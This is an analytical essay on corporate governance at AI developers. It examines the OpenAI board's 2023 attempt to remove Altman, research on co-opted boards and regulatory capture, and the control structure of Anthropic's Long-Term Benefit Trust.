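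The lawyers did not think the board had to dismiss Altman, as his supporters can fairly point out, but they also did not find that he had been candid. They concluded that the November statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", which means the directors gave their real reasons. The summary does not settle whether those reasons were correct. The finding about safety also fits the directors' testimony better than it may seem to, because a board that doubts what its chief executive says can lose confidence in him without having identified any particular unsafe product.

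After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman, gave him back his seat and added three new directors. It also set up an anonymous hotline for staff and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned the replacements lacked the safety experience of the directors who had left.

In April 2026 Farrow and Marantz reported that WilmerHale had produced no written report, and that current and former employees were shocked by how little OpenAI had disclosed. Altman replied that he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told Farrow and Marantz that continuing doubts could lead to another investigation. thezvi calls WilmerHale's review "mostly fake".

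Defenders of the review can cite the number of documents and interviews, and OpenAI's statement that WilmerHale had the authority and resources for a comprehensive inquiry. Some findings were also awkward for Altman, which would be unlikely if the review were a sham. But Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back, and a finding that he had to go could have restarted the revolt. Without a written report, outsiders can't tell how much these circumstances affected the result.

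Neither the jury nor the judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ruled on whether Altman had been honest with his board. In May 2026 the jury decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, and it never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer said the decision was substantive because it showed that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

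### Where the check held and where it broke

To check Altman, the board had to learn of the problem, agree that it mattered, act, and make the action hold.

The directors learned of it late and largely by luck. About a year passed between the launch of ChatGPT and the dismissal. Most of their evidence came from insiders, as Fama and Jensen recommended, but only two insiders were involved. One executive supplied most of the evidence, and another secretly passed it on.

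The directors agreed firmly enough to vote to dismiss Altman, but people who shared a low opinion of his honesty still disagreed about what to do. Murati accepted much of the criticism of his conduct but thought he should stay. Sutskever had wanted to dismiss him for a year, but changed his mind in three days when he saw the harm it might cause.

The board was also able to dismiss Altman. Four directors voted to remove him, and WilmerHale later confirmed that they had the right to do so. The low rate of dismissals at large companies suggests that many boards never get that far. Altman was then reinstated, although no court had overturned the decision and the directors who supported it still had a majority.

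### The case against the directors' judgment

Many people blame the board's inexperience. Sutskever, who was a board member, testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced in board matters". He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". The directors named Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she supported the dismissal, then replaced her within two days. While Altman was out of the job, he texted Murati to ask how things were going, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

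OpenAI's board made a general charge against Altman that employees could not evaluate, whereas Nestlé's board could name a specific breach when it dismissed Laurent Freixe. OpenAI's charge gave employees who trusted Altman little reason to change their minds, and gave those who doubted him no new facts to show colleagues.

The board had a reason to hurry. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have made the discussions disappear, a long inquiry could have ended with the critics leaving instead of Altman. Altman rallied support quickly after his dismissal, which suggests that this fear was sensible. But the board could have spoken to one or two of the people named in the memo and still kept its inquiry secret. It could also have prepared a fuller explanation for the day of the announcement, when it no longer had anything to hide from Altman.

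### The case that the board knew too little

The testimony about ChatGPT, India and the safety review supports the view that outside directors depend too heavily on what executives tell them. McCauley's complaint also fits Adams and Ferreira's theory that chief executives share less information with a stricter board.

By 17 November the directors believed they knew enough to dismiss Altman. Poor information hurt them mainly afterwards, when they had to persuade other people. They had screenshots another executive had selected and accounts nobody had checked. Publishing this material would probably have pointed to Murati as a source, and she was by then running the company at the board's request. Directors with their own access to safety reviews and release records could have shown, without exposing anyone, that Altman's statements contradicted the records.

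Better records might equally have cleared Altman. If they had shown that the model had gone through its review, or that he had made an honest mistake about the lawyers' advice, the directors might have kept him and demanded better reporting.

### The case that legal power was not enough

A third explanation is that no board could have held out once staff, investors and the main supplier of computing power opposed it. The Scientific American opinion article *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concludes that venture capitalists and Microsoft controlled OpenAI regardless of its legal structure. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that unless Altman and Brockman returned there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

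The sequence of events strongly supports this explanation. Between Friday and Tuesday, Altman's conduct did not change and the directors kept their votes, but the likely harm to OpenAI from keeping him out grew. Microsoft made that harm much greater than it would have been at an ordinary company. It already had computers and rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property, so staff who moved there could have resumed much of their work quickly.

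This also weakens the idea that the directors could have let OpenAI collapse for the sake of its mission. Closing the company might have made sense if it had stopped dangerous work, but if almost everyone had gone to Microsoft, the same people would have been building similar models under the same leader, and the nonprofit's board would have had no authority over their work.

Nobody knows how many employees would have left. They wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and signing is safe when nearly all of the staff have signed. But with the invented figures used earlier, even a director who thought there was a seven-in-eight chance that the staff were bluffing would have had to give in.

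The opinion article exaggerates when it calls the board "entirely subordinate to Altman". He came back without a board seat, one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed, and Microsoft's observer had no vote. The staff's motives are also unclear. The share sale gave them a financial reason to want Altman back, but they may also have admired him, feared for their work, or objected to losing a leader without an explanation. Any of these motives could have led someone to sign, so the number of signatures can't show which mattered most.

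### What a better process could have changed

| What the board could have done | What might have improved | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Speak to people named in the memo and hear Altman's reply | Firmer evidence, or a decision to keep him under closer supervision | The risk that he would learn of the inquiry early and organise support |
| Give examples when announcing the dismissal | Fewer signatures from staff who wanted a reason | Staff's financial interest in his return |
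| Choose an interim leader who backed the decision | No second change of leader that weekend | Altman's freedom to work elsewhere |
| Warn Microsoft and ask what it would do | Perhaps no offer of jobs for the whole staff | Microsoft's power to side with Altman anyway |
| Wait until employees had sold their shares | Less money at stake for staff that week | Their remaining shares, and their loyalty |

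These changes would have reinforced each other. A clear explanation could have kept Murati on the board's side, and her support could have kept some managers from signing the letter. If a third of the staff had signed instead of 97%, the directors could probably have kept the company running. With a better process, the dismissal might have held, or the board might at least have won stricter conditions for Altman's return.

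Better planning probably could not have made the board secure. Altman would still have had the loyalty of many senior researchers, and Microsoft would still have had the money and computers to hire them. OpenAI had come to depend on both over several years, and better planning in the last week could not undo that. The staff and Microsoft made the revolt decisive, though the directors' mistakes made it larger and faster than it had to be.

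A more experienced board would also have faced three disputes that careful planning cannot settle. The first is whether any overseers stay independent of the people they watch. OpenAI's new directors took their seats after a revolt in Altman's favour, and it is uncertain whether directors who start that way will. The second is who should appoint directors. OpenAI's old board chose its own members and had no outside body to defend it when the staff turned against it. The third is whether directors who rely on one executive's screenshots need a way to examine the models and records themselves.

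## Whether overseers stay independent of the people they watch

Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman had joined OpenAI's board before he became chief executive in 2019, and the fourth, Toner, had joined later. After Altman's return, two of the three directors were new and had joined as part of the deal that brought him back. The usual tests of independence don't capture this difference because they don't cover when or how a director joined.

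Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. It can begin when executives choose their own overseers, or when the two sides become friends. Overseers may also hope for jobs with the people they watch, or come to see problems the way the industry does. None of this requires a bribe. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that officials and firms can learn from past behaviour what each stands to gain from leniency. Whistleblower protection and similar defences against bribery then achieve little, because there is no secret agreement to expose.

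### Bargaining over board seats

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how a board can still monitor a chief executive who helps choose its members. In their model, as in Taylor's model of dismissals, directors keep revising their estimate of the chief executive's ability and replace one who seems worse than a likely successor. Otherwise they bargain with the chief executive, explicitly or implicitly, over pay and who will fill vacant board seats. The chief executive wants directors who will investigate less, since an investigation can end in dismissal.

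The chief executive's bargaining power comes from the gap between their estimated ability and a likely successor's. In an invented example, a successor would earn the company $100 million a year. The directors expect $105 million from a fairly new chief executive, but see a 30% chance that investigating would show the true figure to be $80 million. Investigating is then worth 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million, because they could replace a weak executive. After several excellent years, they expect $150 million and see only a 2% chance of finding that the true figure is $80 million, so investigating is worth $0.4 million. If the chief executive offers to give up $1 million in pay for two friendlier directors, the board should refuse early on but accept after the good years.

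The directors in this example give up oversight because it has become almost worthless to the company, not because they are weak. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) explains that, in theory, boards should monitor talented chief executives less. But the directors in the model look only for signs that the executive is bad at the job, not for misuse of a critical asset. If closer oversight had a 1% chance each year of stopping a misuse that would cost outsiders $2 billion, it would be worth $20 million a year to those outsiders, however well the company was doing, yet directors who counted only profits would still give it up for $1 million.

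Graham, Kim and Leary tested the theory on data from 1920 to 2011 in *CEO-Board Dynamics*. Boards became more independent when a new chief executive arrived and less independent the longer that person stayed, especially after strong results. Chief executives also became more likely to chair the board. These changes went in the direction the model predicts, but a chief executive's time in office had a small effect, so such bargaining probably explains only part of how boards change.

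### Directors who arrive under the chief executive

A co-opted director is one who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured co-option at about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010 as

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors.

On the average board, independent directors held 69% of seats, but about half of them had joined after the chief executive they were supposed to watch took office. Only about a third of the board consisted of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office.

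Coles and colleagues then estimated how closely forced departures followed poor share returns. A higher figure in the table means a closer link, and zero would mean returns made no difference.

| Share of the board that is co-opted | Link between poor returns and dismissal |
|---|---|
| 47% (the average) | 1.33 |
| 79% (one standard deviation higher) | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0.09 |

An increase of one standard deviation in co-option weakened the link between performance and dismissal by almost two-thirds. The same increase was associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year, but not with a closer tie between pay and results. Once Coles and colleagues accounted for co-option, the usual measure of board independence, the share of independent directors, had no significant effect on dismissals. This may be one reason why studies that count independent directors so often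 find no effect.

Long-serving chief executives tend to have more co-opted boards, and they may have kept their jobs because they were good at them. Coles and colleagues allowed for this by removing the part of co-option that time in office explains. Most of their results held, though in one demanding test the effect on dismissals was no longer statistically significant. Their measure of forced departures is also rough, because it counts every chief executive who left before turning 60.

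After Enron, the stock exchanges' rules led companies that lacked an independent majority to add independent directors. These directors joined under the sitting chief executive, so they also counted as co-opted, and formal independence and co-option rose together. Coles and colleagues used this change to test the effects of co-option again and found broadly the same harm. This is hard to reconcile with Guo and Masulis, who found that companies forced to comply became quicker to dismiss failing leaders. Both findings may be right, because the rules also put independent directors in charge of nominations, so a director who joined in 2004 probably owed the chief executive less than one who joined in 1998.

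A director's date of arrival is only a proxy for loyalty. By that measure, the director who proposed removing Paul Kruse as Blue Bell's chairman counts as co-opted, although a new investor had put him on the board. So does Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman.

*The bright side of co‐opted boards* reports that companies whose boards are more co-opted innovate more, apparently because managers who don't fear for their jobs can take risks on research. These managers are protected by the same weak link between results and dismissal that worried Coles and colleagues. An AI developer might want a board that forgives failed experiments, but a board that is slow to dismiss executives may also tolerate other failings. According to Miah (2025), co-opted boards also adopt provisions against takeovers, which make it harder for outsiders to discipline managers.

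### Friends, and friends of friends

Directors can also have social ties to a chief executive without owing them their board seats. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, checked whether directors at the 100 largest American companies from 1996 to 2005 shared a university, military service, a home region, an academic discipline or an industry with the chief executive. By the conventional definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority. The figure fell to 62% when directors also had to be socially independent.

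In 2000, ten of the thirteen directors of Cardinal Health, a healthcare company, were conventionally independent. One of the ten came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job. Four others also had informal ties to the chief executive, which left five of the ten with no such ties.

Hwang and Kim found that a conventionally independent board majority made no significant difference to the chief executive's pay. A majority that was also socially independent was associated with pay that was $3.3 million lower, about a quarter of the $12.8 million average. Among conventionally independent boards, those with too many social ties to the chief executive also linked dismissal less closely to performance. Hwang and Kim doubt that the higher pay arises because complex companies need both a highly paid leader and a friendly board,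 since the extra pay associated with these boards also predicted worse performance afterwards.

Making friendships between directors and chief executives public may restrain pay without making dismissal more likely. Balsam, Kwack and Lee (2017), in *Network connections, CEO compensation and involuntary turnover*, found that chief executives earned more when a director was a friend of a friend, but not when a director was a direct friend. They suggest that directors with visible ties avoid generous pay that might cause outrage. Chief executives with either kind of tie were forced out less often.

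Gifts can create similar obligations. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* reports higher excess pay for chief executives whose companies donate to directors' charities. The NYSE's specific tests do not cover such gifts, as the Oracle case showed.

Shared background is weak evidence of friendship, though, since two people may have attended the same large university decades apart. Treating a shared industry as a tie also counts a director's industry knowledge against them, which would rule out many of the people best able to understand an AI developer's work.

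### When the next job is with the people an official watches

Executives don't usually appoint their regulators, but they may later hire them. The revolving door is the movement of people between an overseer and the organisations it oversees. Some people expect officials to go easy on firms that might later employ them. Others think firms hire officials for their skill, which gives ambitious officials a reason to master the rules and enforce them strictly.

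Some of the best evidence of favouritism concerns patent examiners, who decide whether inventors get exclusive rights. Many leave for the law firms that file applications. The US patent office sends each application to a specialised unit, which assigns it to an examiner more or less at random, so examiners can't pick easy cases from firms they like. Supervisors are busy and approve most of what junior examiners decide.

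*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million patent applications to their examiners and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers. They also granted 6.2% to 11% more to other firms in the same postal district, where they might also have hoped to work. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Later patents cited the future employers' patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that examiners had approved weaker inventions.

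The evidence on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, mostly points the other way. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014 manuscript, published in final form in 2015), deHaan, Koh and colleagues followed 336 trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounts. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers treated a case as tougher if it brought in more money, led to a referral for criminal prosecution, or named the chief executive as a defendant.

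deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later joined firms specialising in defending SEC cases had been tougher while in government. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a typical firm, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation had 28% more in damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. However, some outcomes were weaker for lawyers who worked in Washington before joining specialist firms, and for those who later joined firms with many former SEC staff. The researchers also could not see investigations that the SEC dropped before filing a case, where a favour would be easiest to hide.

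*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) examines the online CVs of about 34,000 current and former bank regulators. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if banks rewarded leniency. This fits the idea that strict enforcement teaches skills that banks will pay for, but the evidence is indirect. Banks under pressure may hire anyone who knows the rules, including officials who were lenient. Lucca and colleagues also accept that their data cannot rule out favours in individual cases.

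*From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026) also found leniency, this time in criminal cases. Federal prosecutors who later left for private practice had treated corporate defendants more gently than colleagues who stayed, most clearly in cases involving large law firms, their most likely future employers. But Miller and Curry could not observe cases in which prosecutors charged an individual instead of the company. deHaan and colleagues counted a charge against the chief executive as a sign of toughness, so the same prosecutor could appear lenient in one study and tough in the other.

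Some of the remaining conflict arises because the researchers made different comparisons. Tabakovic and Wollmann could check how the same examiner treated different firms. deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers with one another, so they could miss a lawyer who was tougher than most colleagues but still spared one favoured firm. The kind of work probably matters too. SEC lawyers argue against the firms that may hire them, so they can show their skill by fighting a case hard, whereas an examiner who rejects a weak patent impresses far fewer people.

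### Seeing problems as the industry does

An overseer who isn't seeking a job in the industry may still be lenient after years of learning what it considers normal. A study of SEC accountants who check companies' financial statements comes close to isolating this effect (Kubic, Silva and Toynbee, 2026). One of the researchers describes it in Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* Accountants who had once worked for a large accounting firm were less likely to spot an error if that firm had audited the company, even though they had no financial stake in the result and no continuing relationship with either business. The bias faded as they spent more years at the SEC.

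deHaan and colleagues found no such pattern among lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms, although that part of their data was small. An accountant may also be more exposed to the problem than a trial lawyer. Someone who learned at a firm that a certain treatment of revenue is acceptable may not notice that it is wrong, whereas a trial lawyer starts with a case that someone else has already found suspicious.

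Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, consider the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive. They are concerned instead that division heads who come from the industry may bring its assumptions with them and apply them to a whole programme of work. A rule against taking industry jobs later would not address this.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to promote the industry it regulated. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the wartime nuclear programme. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the AEC both to encourage them and to protect the public from them. The same commissioners who wanted reactors to succeed also decided whether they were safe enough to build.

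The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put its regulatory staff under a separate director in 1961, but both sides still answered to the commissioners. By the early 1970s this arrangement had lost much of its credibility. At long public hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to stop a reactor's core from melting, some experts from the AEC's own laboratories disputed the agency's assurances that the systems would work.

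Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975, while another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research, development and weapons. Unlike the AEC, the NRC did not have to promote nuclear power, and it had its own budget and research office.

The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and licences, and it still needed engineers with experience in the industry, the navy or the national laboratories. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. The commission also thought the agency focused too much on licensing new plants and too little on how existing ones were run.

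A new law can change an agency's duties faster than it can change its employees' habits. Still, the accident doesn't show that splitting up the AEC failed, since nobody knows how the AEC would have handled the same plants. Later critics have mostly accused the NRC of being too cautious, and in 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. A regulator with no duty to promote an industry may become too cautious because it gets blamed for accidents and gets little credit for cheap electricity.

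A company can easily repeat the Atomic Energy Commission's mistake of making the same people responsible for both promoting a technology and regulating it. If the people who test an AI model report to the executive who has promised to release it, that executive has the same conflict of interest as the commissioners. Having the testers report separately to the board removes this conflict, but it doesn't change their training or friendships.

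### What the remedies cost

A cooling-off period makes officials wait before they work for the industry, but American rules mostly restrict lobbying and advocacy aimed at current officials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012). Apart from narrow exceptions for bank examiners and people who award government contracts, former officials can usually take the job as long as they don't contact their old agency on the new employer's behalf. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), the legal scholar Asaf Eckstein and two co-authors report that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executive officers at S&P 500 companies had worked in government. More than a third of the 495 had moved in less than two years, but only 128 had stayed in the same sector.

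Even these weak limits matter to officials. Some of the limits apply only above a certain salary, and *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found in federal payroll records that unusually many employees earned just below it, especially at agencies with broad regulatory powers. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and the same clustering appeared there only from 2014, according to ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023). Some officials had apparently turned down pay to stay exempt from the limits. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found similar behaviour among congressional staff, so any limit that depends on salary is easy to avoid.

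Tighter revolving-door limits may cause little loss of staff on average. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that they would reduce the supply of federal workers by only 0.14%, according to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*. But no AI developer would try to hire most of those workers. Among bank regulators, the best educated already leave soonest. Of those who started in 1988, 88% stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Tabakovic and Wollmann, despite their findings, warn that restrictions could keep talented people from joining the patent office and remove a reason to work hard.

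Term limits help keep directors independent, because a director's friendship with the chief executive tends to deepen with time. But an accountant's bias towards a former employer fades with time, so a short limit would remove inspectors who used to work for the company they watch just as they were becoming more independent. An agency can avoid this by rotating inspectors between companies instead of limiting their terms.

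Term limits for directors can also increase co-option. In Coles and colleagues' data, the average chief executive had been in office for eight years, and on average 47% of the board had joined under the current chief executive. If directors had to leave after nine years and their departures were evenly spread, a chief executive with eight years in office would have seen 89% of the board join. A term limit for directors therefore needs a matching limit for the chief executive, or someone other than the chief executive to choose new directors.

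Paying an overseer's staff more reduces the temptation without driving anyone away, and it is affordable where the gap with private pay is modest. Patent examiners with two years' experience, for example, earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while those who leave can make $100,000 to $160,000. But AI developers offer leading researchers packages worth millions of dollars a year, largely in shares, which no government pay scale is likely to match. An overseer can at least require its staff to sell any shares they hold in the companies they watch.

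### A field in which almost everyone has a connection

Few people can test a leading AI model thoroughly, and most of them have worked for a company that develops such models or would like to. An evaluator may therefore depend on a company for their current contract, have friends on its staff, hope for a job there, and share its view of which risks are realistic.

Strict rules against conflicts of interest would quickly shrink the pool of available evaluators. Suppose 1,000 people could do the work, but leading developers employ 600 of them and another 200 left one of those developers within the past two years. An oversight body that needs 60 evaluators and excludes both groups must recruit them from the remaining 200. If it also bars its staff from joining a developer for two years after they leave, and half of the 200 lose interest, it must recruit 60 of 100. It would probably hire too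 few people, or less able ones, and then rely more on what the developers told it. The Federal Aviation Administration's dependence on Boeing's employees shows the risk of such reliance.

Strict independence is much easier to require when the task is to catch deliberate misuse, because that takes less technical expertise. An overseer could hire for it from banks, accounting firms or the police, and keep those staff entirely free of ties to the industry. To judge whether a model is safe, it would have to accept people with industry ties, make them declare those ties, and bar them from evaluating their most recent employer. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, even that last rule could leave an experienced evaluator with little work.

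The hope of a job with a developer could make these evaluators softer or tougher, probably depending largely on what they are allowed to publish. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw and can report it under their own name demonstrates a skill that developers want to hire, much as an SEC lawyer does in court. If the report stays confidential and the company decides whether to renew the contract, the evaluator gains little by finding more flaws. AI tools may reduce the number of specialists an overseer needs, but the best tools will often come from the companies it examines.

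An oversight body could test whether the prospect of a job with a developer biases its evaluators by assigning them to developers at random and recording every concern they raised, including those they dropped. A second team, whose members the first team did not know, would retest a sample of the same models. The body would then follow the evaluators' careers for several years. If those who later joined a developer had missed more problems in its models than in its rivals', that would be strong evidence of favouritism. If they had missed fewer problems at every developer than colleagues who stayed, that would suggest that job prospects are associated with skill and effort. Evaluators who hope to work for any developer might be lenient with all of them, which only the second team's results could reveal. The samples would be small, so clear answers might take years, and several bodies would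 do better to pool their records.

Evidence on who proposed each board director is missing, so Coles and colleagues had to infer directors' loyalty from when they joined. Joining dates cannot distinguish a chief executive's friend from an investor's representative who joined in the same month. If directors chosen by outsiders dismissed failing or dishonest leaders more readily than others who joined at the same time, the method of appointment would matter more than the date.

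## Who should appoint and remove the overseers

Whoever appoints a director can usually also remove them. The table shows who could replace a company director or other overseer who had displeased the leader.

| Who appoints | Who can replace an overseer who displeases the leader | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | The leader, by leaving the director off the next list of candidates | Directors stay quiet to keep their seats |
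| Many small shareholders | The shareholders, who usually accept the board's own candidates | Nobody gains enough from finding better ones |
| A controlling shareholder | That shareholder, who may also be the leader | No director can afford to oppose the controller |
| The sitting overseers | A majority of colleagues | Outsiders cannot correct a board that goes wrong |
| An outside trust or foundation | The trustees | Trustees may be passive, or other people may be able to change the trust's terms |
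| The government | A president or minister | Politicians may prefer a compliant overseer |

The research on co-opted boards is already a reason not to let executives choose the overseers. Ordinary shareholders are a weak alternative because a contested election costs the challenger far more than the challenger gains. Suppose replacing two weak directors would raise a company's value by $500 million, and the campaign would cost $10 million. An investor who owns 1% of the company and runs the campaign would receive only $5 million of the gain, so the weak directors stand unopposed.

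### Directors who answer to a controlling shareholder

A shareholder with most of the votes does not have that problem, but may be the person who most needs watching. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017) argue in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* that directors chosen by a controlling shareholder cannot be expected to check that shareholder. The controller decides whether they keep their seats and can reward them in other ways, while the public investors they are supposed to protect can do neither. This holds even if a director has no friendship or business with the controller, so stricter tests of independence would not help.

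A hypothetical director who earns $300,000 a year and hopes to serve five more years stands to earn $1.5 million. If opposing the controller raises the chance of losing the seat from 5% to 70%, opposition costs the director an expected $975,000 (0.65 × $1.5 million). Most of that cost disappears if someone other than the controller decides on reappointment, or if the director cannot be reappointed.

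Bebchuk and Hamdani would give public investors at least the power to veto the appointment and removal of some independent directors. These directors would take the lead when the controller's interests conflict with other shareholders', such as when the controller sells property to the company. Some countries already have rules of this kind. Italian law, for example, reserves at least one board seat for a candidate from a list that minority shareholders put forward.

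Delaware's courts are less pessimistic. Martha Stewart, the television presenter, held about 94% of the votes in her company, but in *Beam v. Stewart* (2004) the state's Supreme Court ruled that her power to elect the directors did not by itself make them dependent on her. Like Fama and Jensen, the justices expected directors to care about their own reputations.

Goshen and Hamdani (2016) argue instead in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* that control is worth protecting, because some founders see value in a plan that other investors cannot yet recognise and need secure control to carry it out. Hamdani wrote both papers, and they are compatible because directors who judge only conflicts of interest would leave the founder free to set strategy.

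I find Bebchuk and Hamdani more convincing about incentives, because the threat of losing a seat is more definite than the reward of a reputation for independence. But their remedy suits ordinary companies better than the custodian of a critical asset. Public investors want protection from a founder who takes money from the company, but they have much less reason to stop one who uses an AI model in a way that harms outsiders and raises the share price. Checking that kind of misuse requires overseers appointed by a body that does not depend on the company's profits.

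### Boards that choose their own members

A board that fills its own vacancies doesn't answer to executives or investors. OpenAI's nonprofit board worked this way in 2023, and so did the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to that board to protect the brand's social mission.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. Seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund investments in protest, according to Fortune (2026). The legal scholar Jesse Fried told the magazine that Ben & Jerry's directors "could do whatever they wanted" at Unilever's expense and "couldn't easily be removed". He considered the arrangement a mistake and saw the same flaw in OpenAI's old structure.

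That freedom appeals to those who want a check on executives, but an overseer whose members nobody can dismiss may still lose a fight with someone who can rewrite the rules. In December 2025, the ice-cream business, by then a separate company called Magnum, introduced a nine-year term limit for the Ben & Jerry's board, which made its chair ineligible to continue.

### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

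An outside trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. The company first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who there can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with its mission.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the shares began trading, describes five classes of stock.

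| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | A single share with 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
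| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Zinner (2026), drawing on the final prospectus, reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders' share is enough to decide those seats. The trust elects the other four, although one of them requires additional approval.

A majority of Anthropic's founders must agree on how to use their votes. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if no majority agrees, those votes are cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders lose these votes once fewer than three of them have remained in the company for 90 days. Until then, they keep the votes even if they give away nearly all their other shares, and issuing new stock does not dilute their voting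 power.

The trust's authority grew slowly. In 2023, Anthropic planned for the trust to elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to Anthropic.

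One of the five trustee seats was empty at the listing. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. Terms last one year, and trustees can be reappointed without limit.

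Before appointing a new trustee, the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. One of its members is Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq usually bars executives from such committees but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls its board. Guo and Masulis's findings on nominating committees suggest that her presence could matter. However, the trust picks its four directors itself, and the committee cannot veto a new trustee. The notice does give an executive a chance to object in private before the appointment.

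The filing denies trustees authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. Any such power probably works mostly through the directors. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found that the charter then in force required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees who objected could then ask their directors to stop the action.

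Dario Amodei therefore cannot dismiss a director whom the trust elected, and he needs other founders to agree before he can dismiss one of the other three. On paper, these directors are much better protected than most.

### Who can change the trust's terms

The protection lasts only as long as the trust does. The pre-listing charter required the trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders, to convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock. loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

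In 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the terms of Anthropic's trust without the trustees' consent, according to an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. AI Lab Watch, a blog that monitored AI developers' safety practices, later argued that the trust might be powerless for this reason. Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The obvious worry at the time was that large investors would remove the trust if it cost them money.

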